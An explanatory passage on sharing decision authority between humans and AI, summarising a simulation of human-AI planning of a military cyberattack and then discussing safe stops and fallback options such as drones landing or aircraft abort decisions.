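Taking authority from the machine can even make matters worse if nobody is ready to use it. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an hour in which a human and an AI plan a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. They have to weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians, such as cutting hospital communications. The AI's authority *U* changes at the rate

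0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*

where *T* is the human's trust in the AI, *S* is how well the two share an understanding of the situation, and *σ* is uncertainty about the environment. At the start, *T* is 0.40, *S* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.35, so authority grows at a rate of 0.18.

The arrangement worked for the first half hour. Then trust collapsed faster than the system could gradually reduce the AI's authority, so the AI lost that authority abruptly. The balance between military advantage and civilian harm was acceptable for only 44% of the hour. This is partly because the model's design makes military advantage depend on the AI's authority. No people took part, so the result illustrates how a sudden withdrawal could fail but is not evidence of how often it does.

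The planners in that scenario could still delay the attack or call it off. When both human and machine are unreliable, delaying or stopping can be better than letting either decide. If a correct decision is worth 100, a wrong one nothing and a safe stop 70, stopping is better than relying on a machine that is right 60% of the time or a human who is right 55% of the time. It is worse than relying on the human from the original example, who was right 75% of the time.

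Designers can prepare fallback options. A drone could land, a robot could stop, and a factory could use simple safety equipment that does not depend on AI. An aircraft at V1 cannot safely delay the decision to continue or abort takeoff, so its designers and crew have to prepare for that decision before the aircraft starts down the runway.
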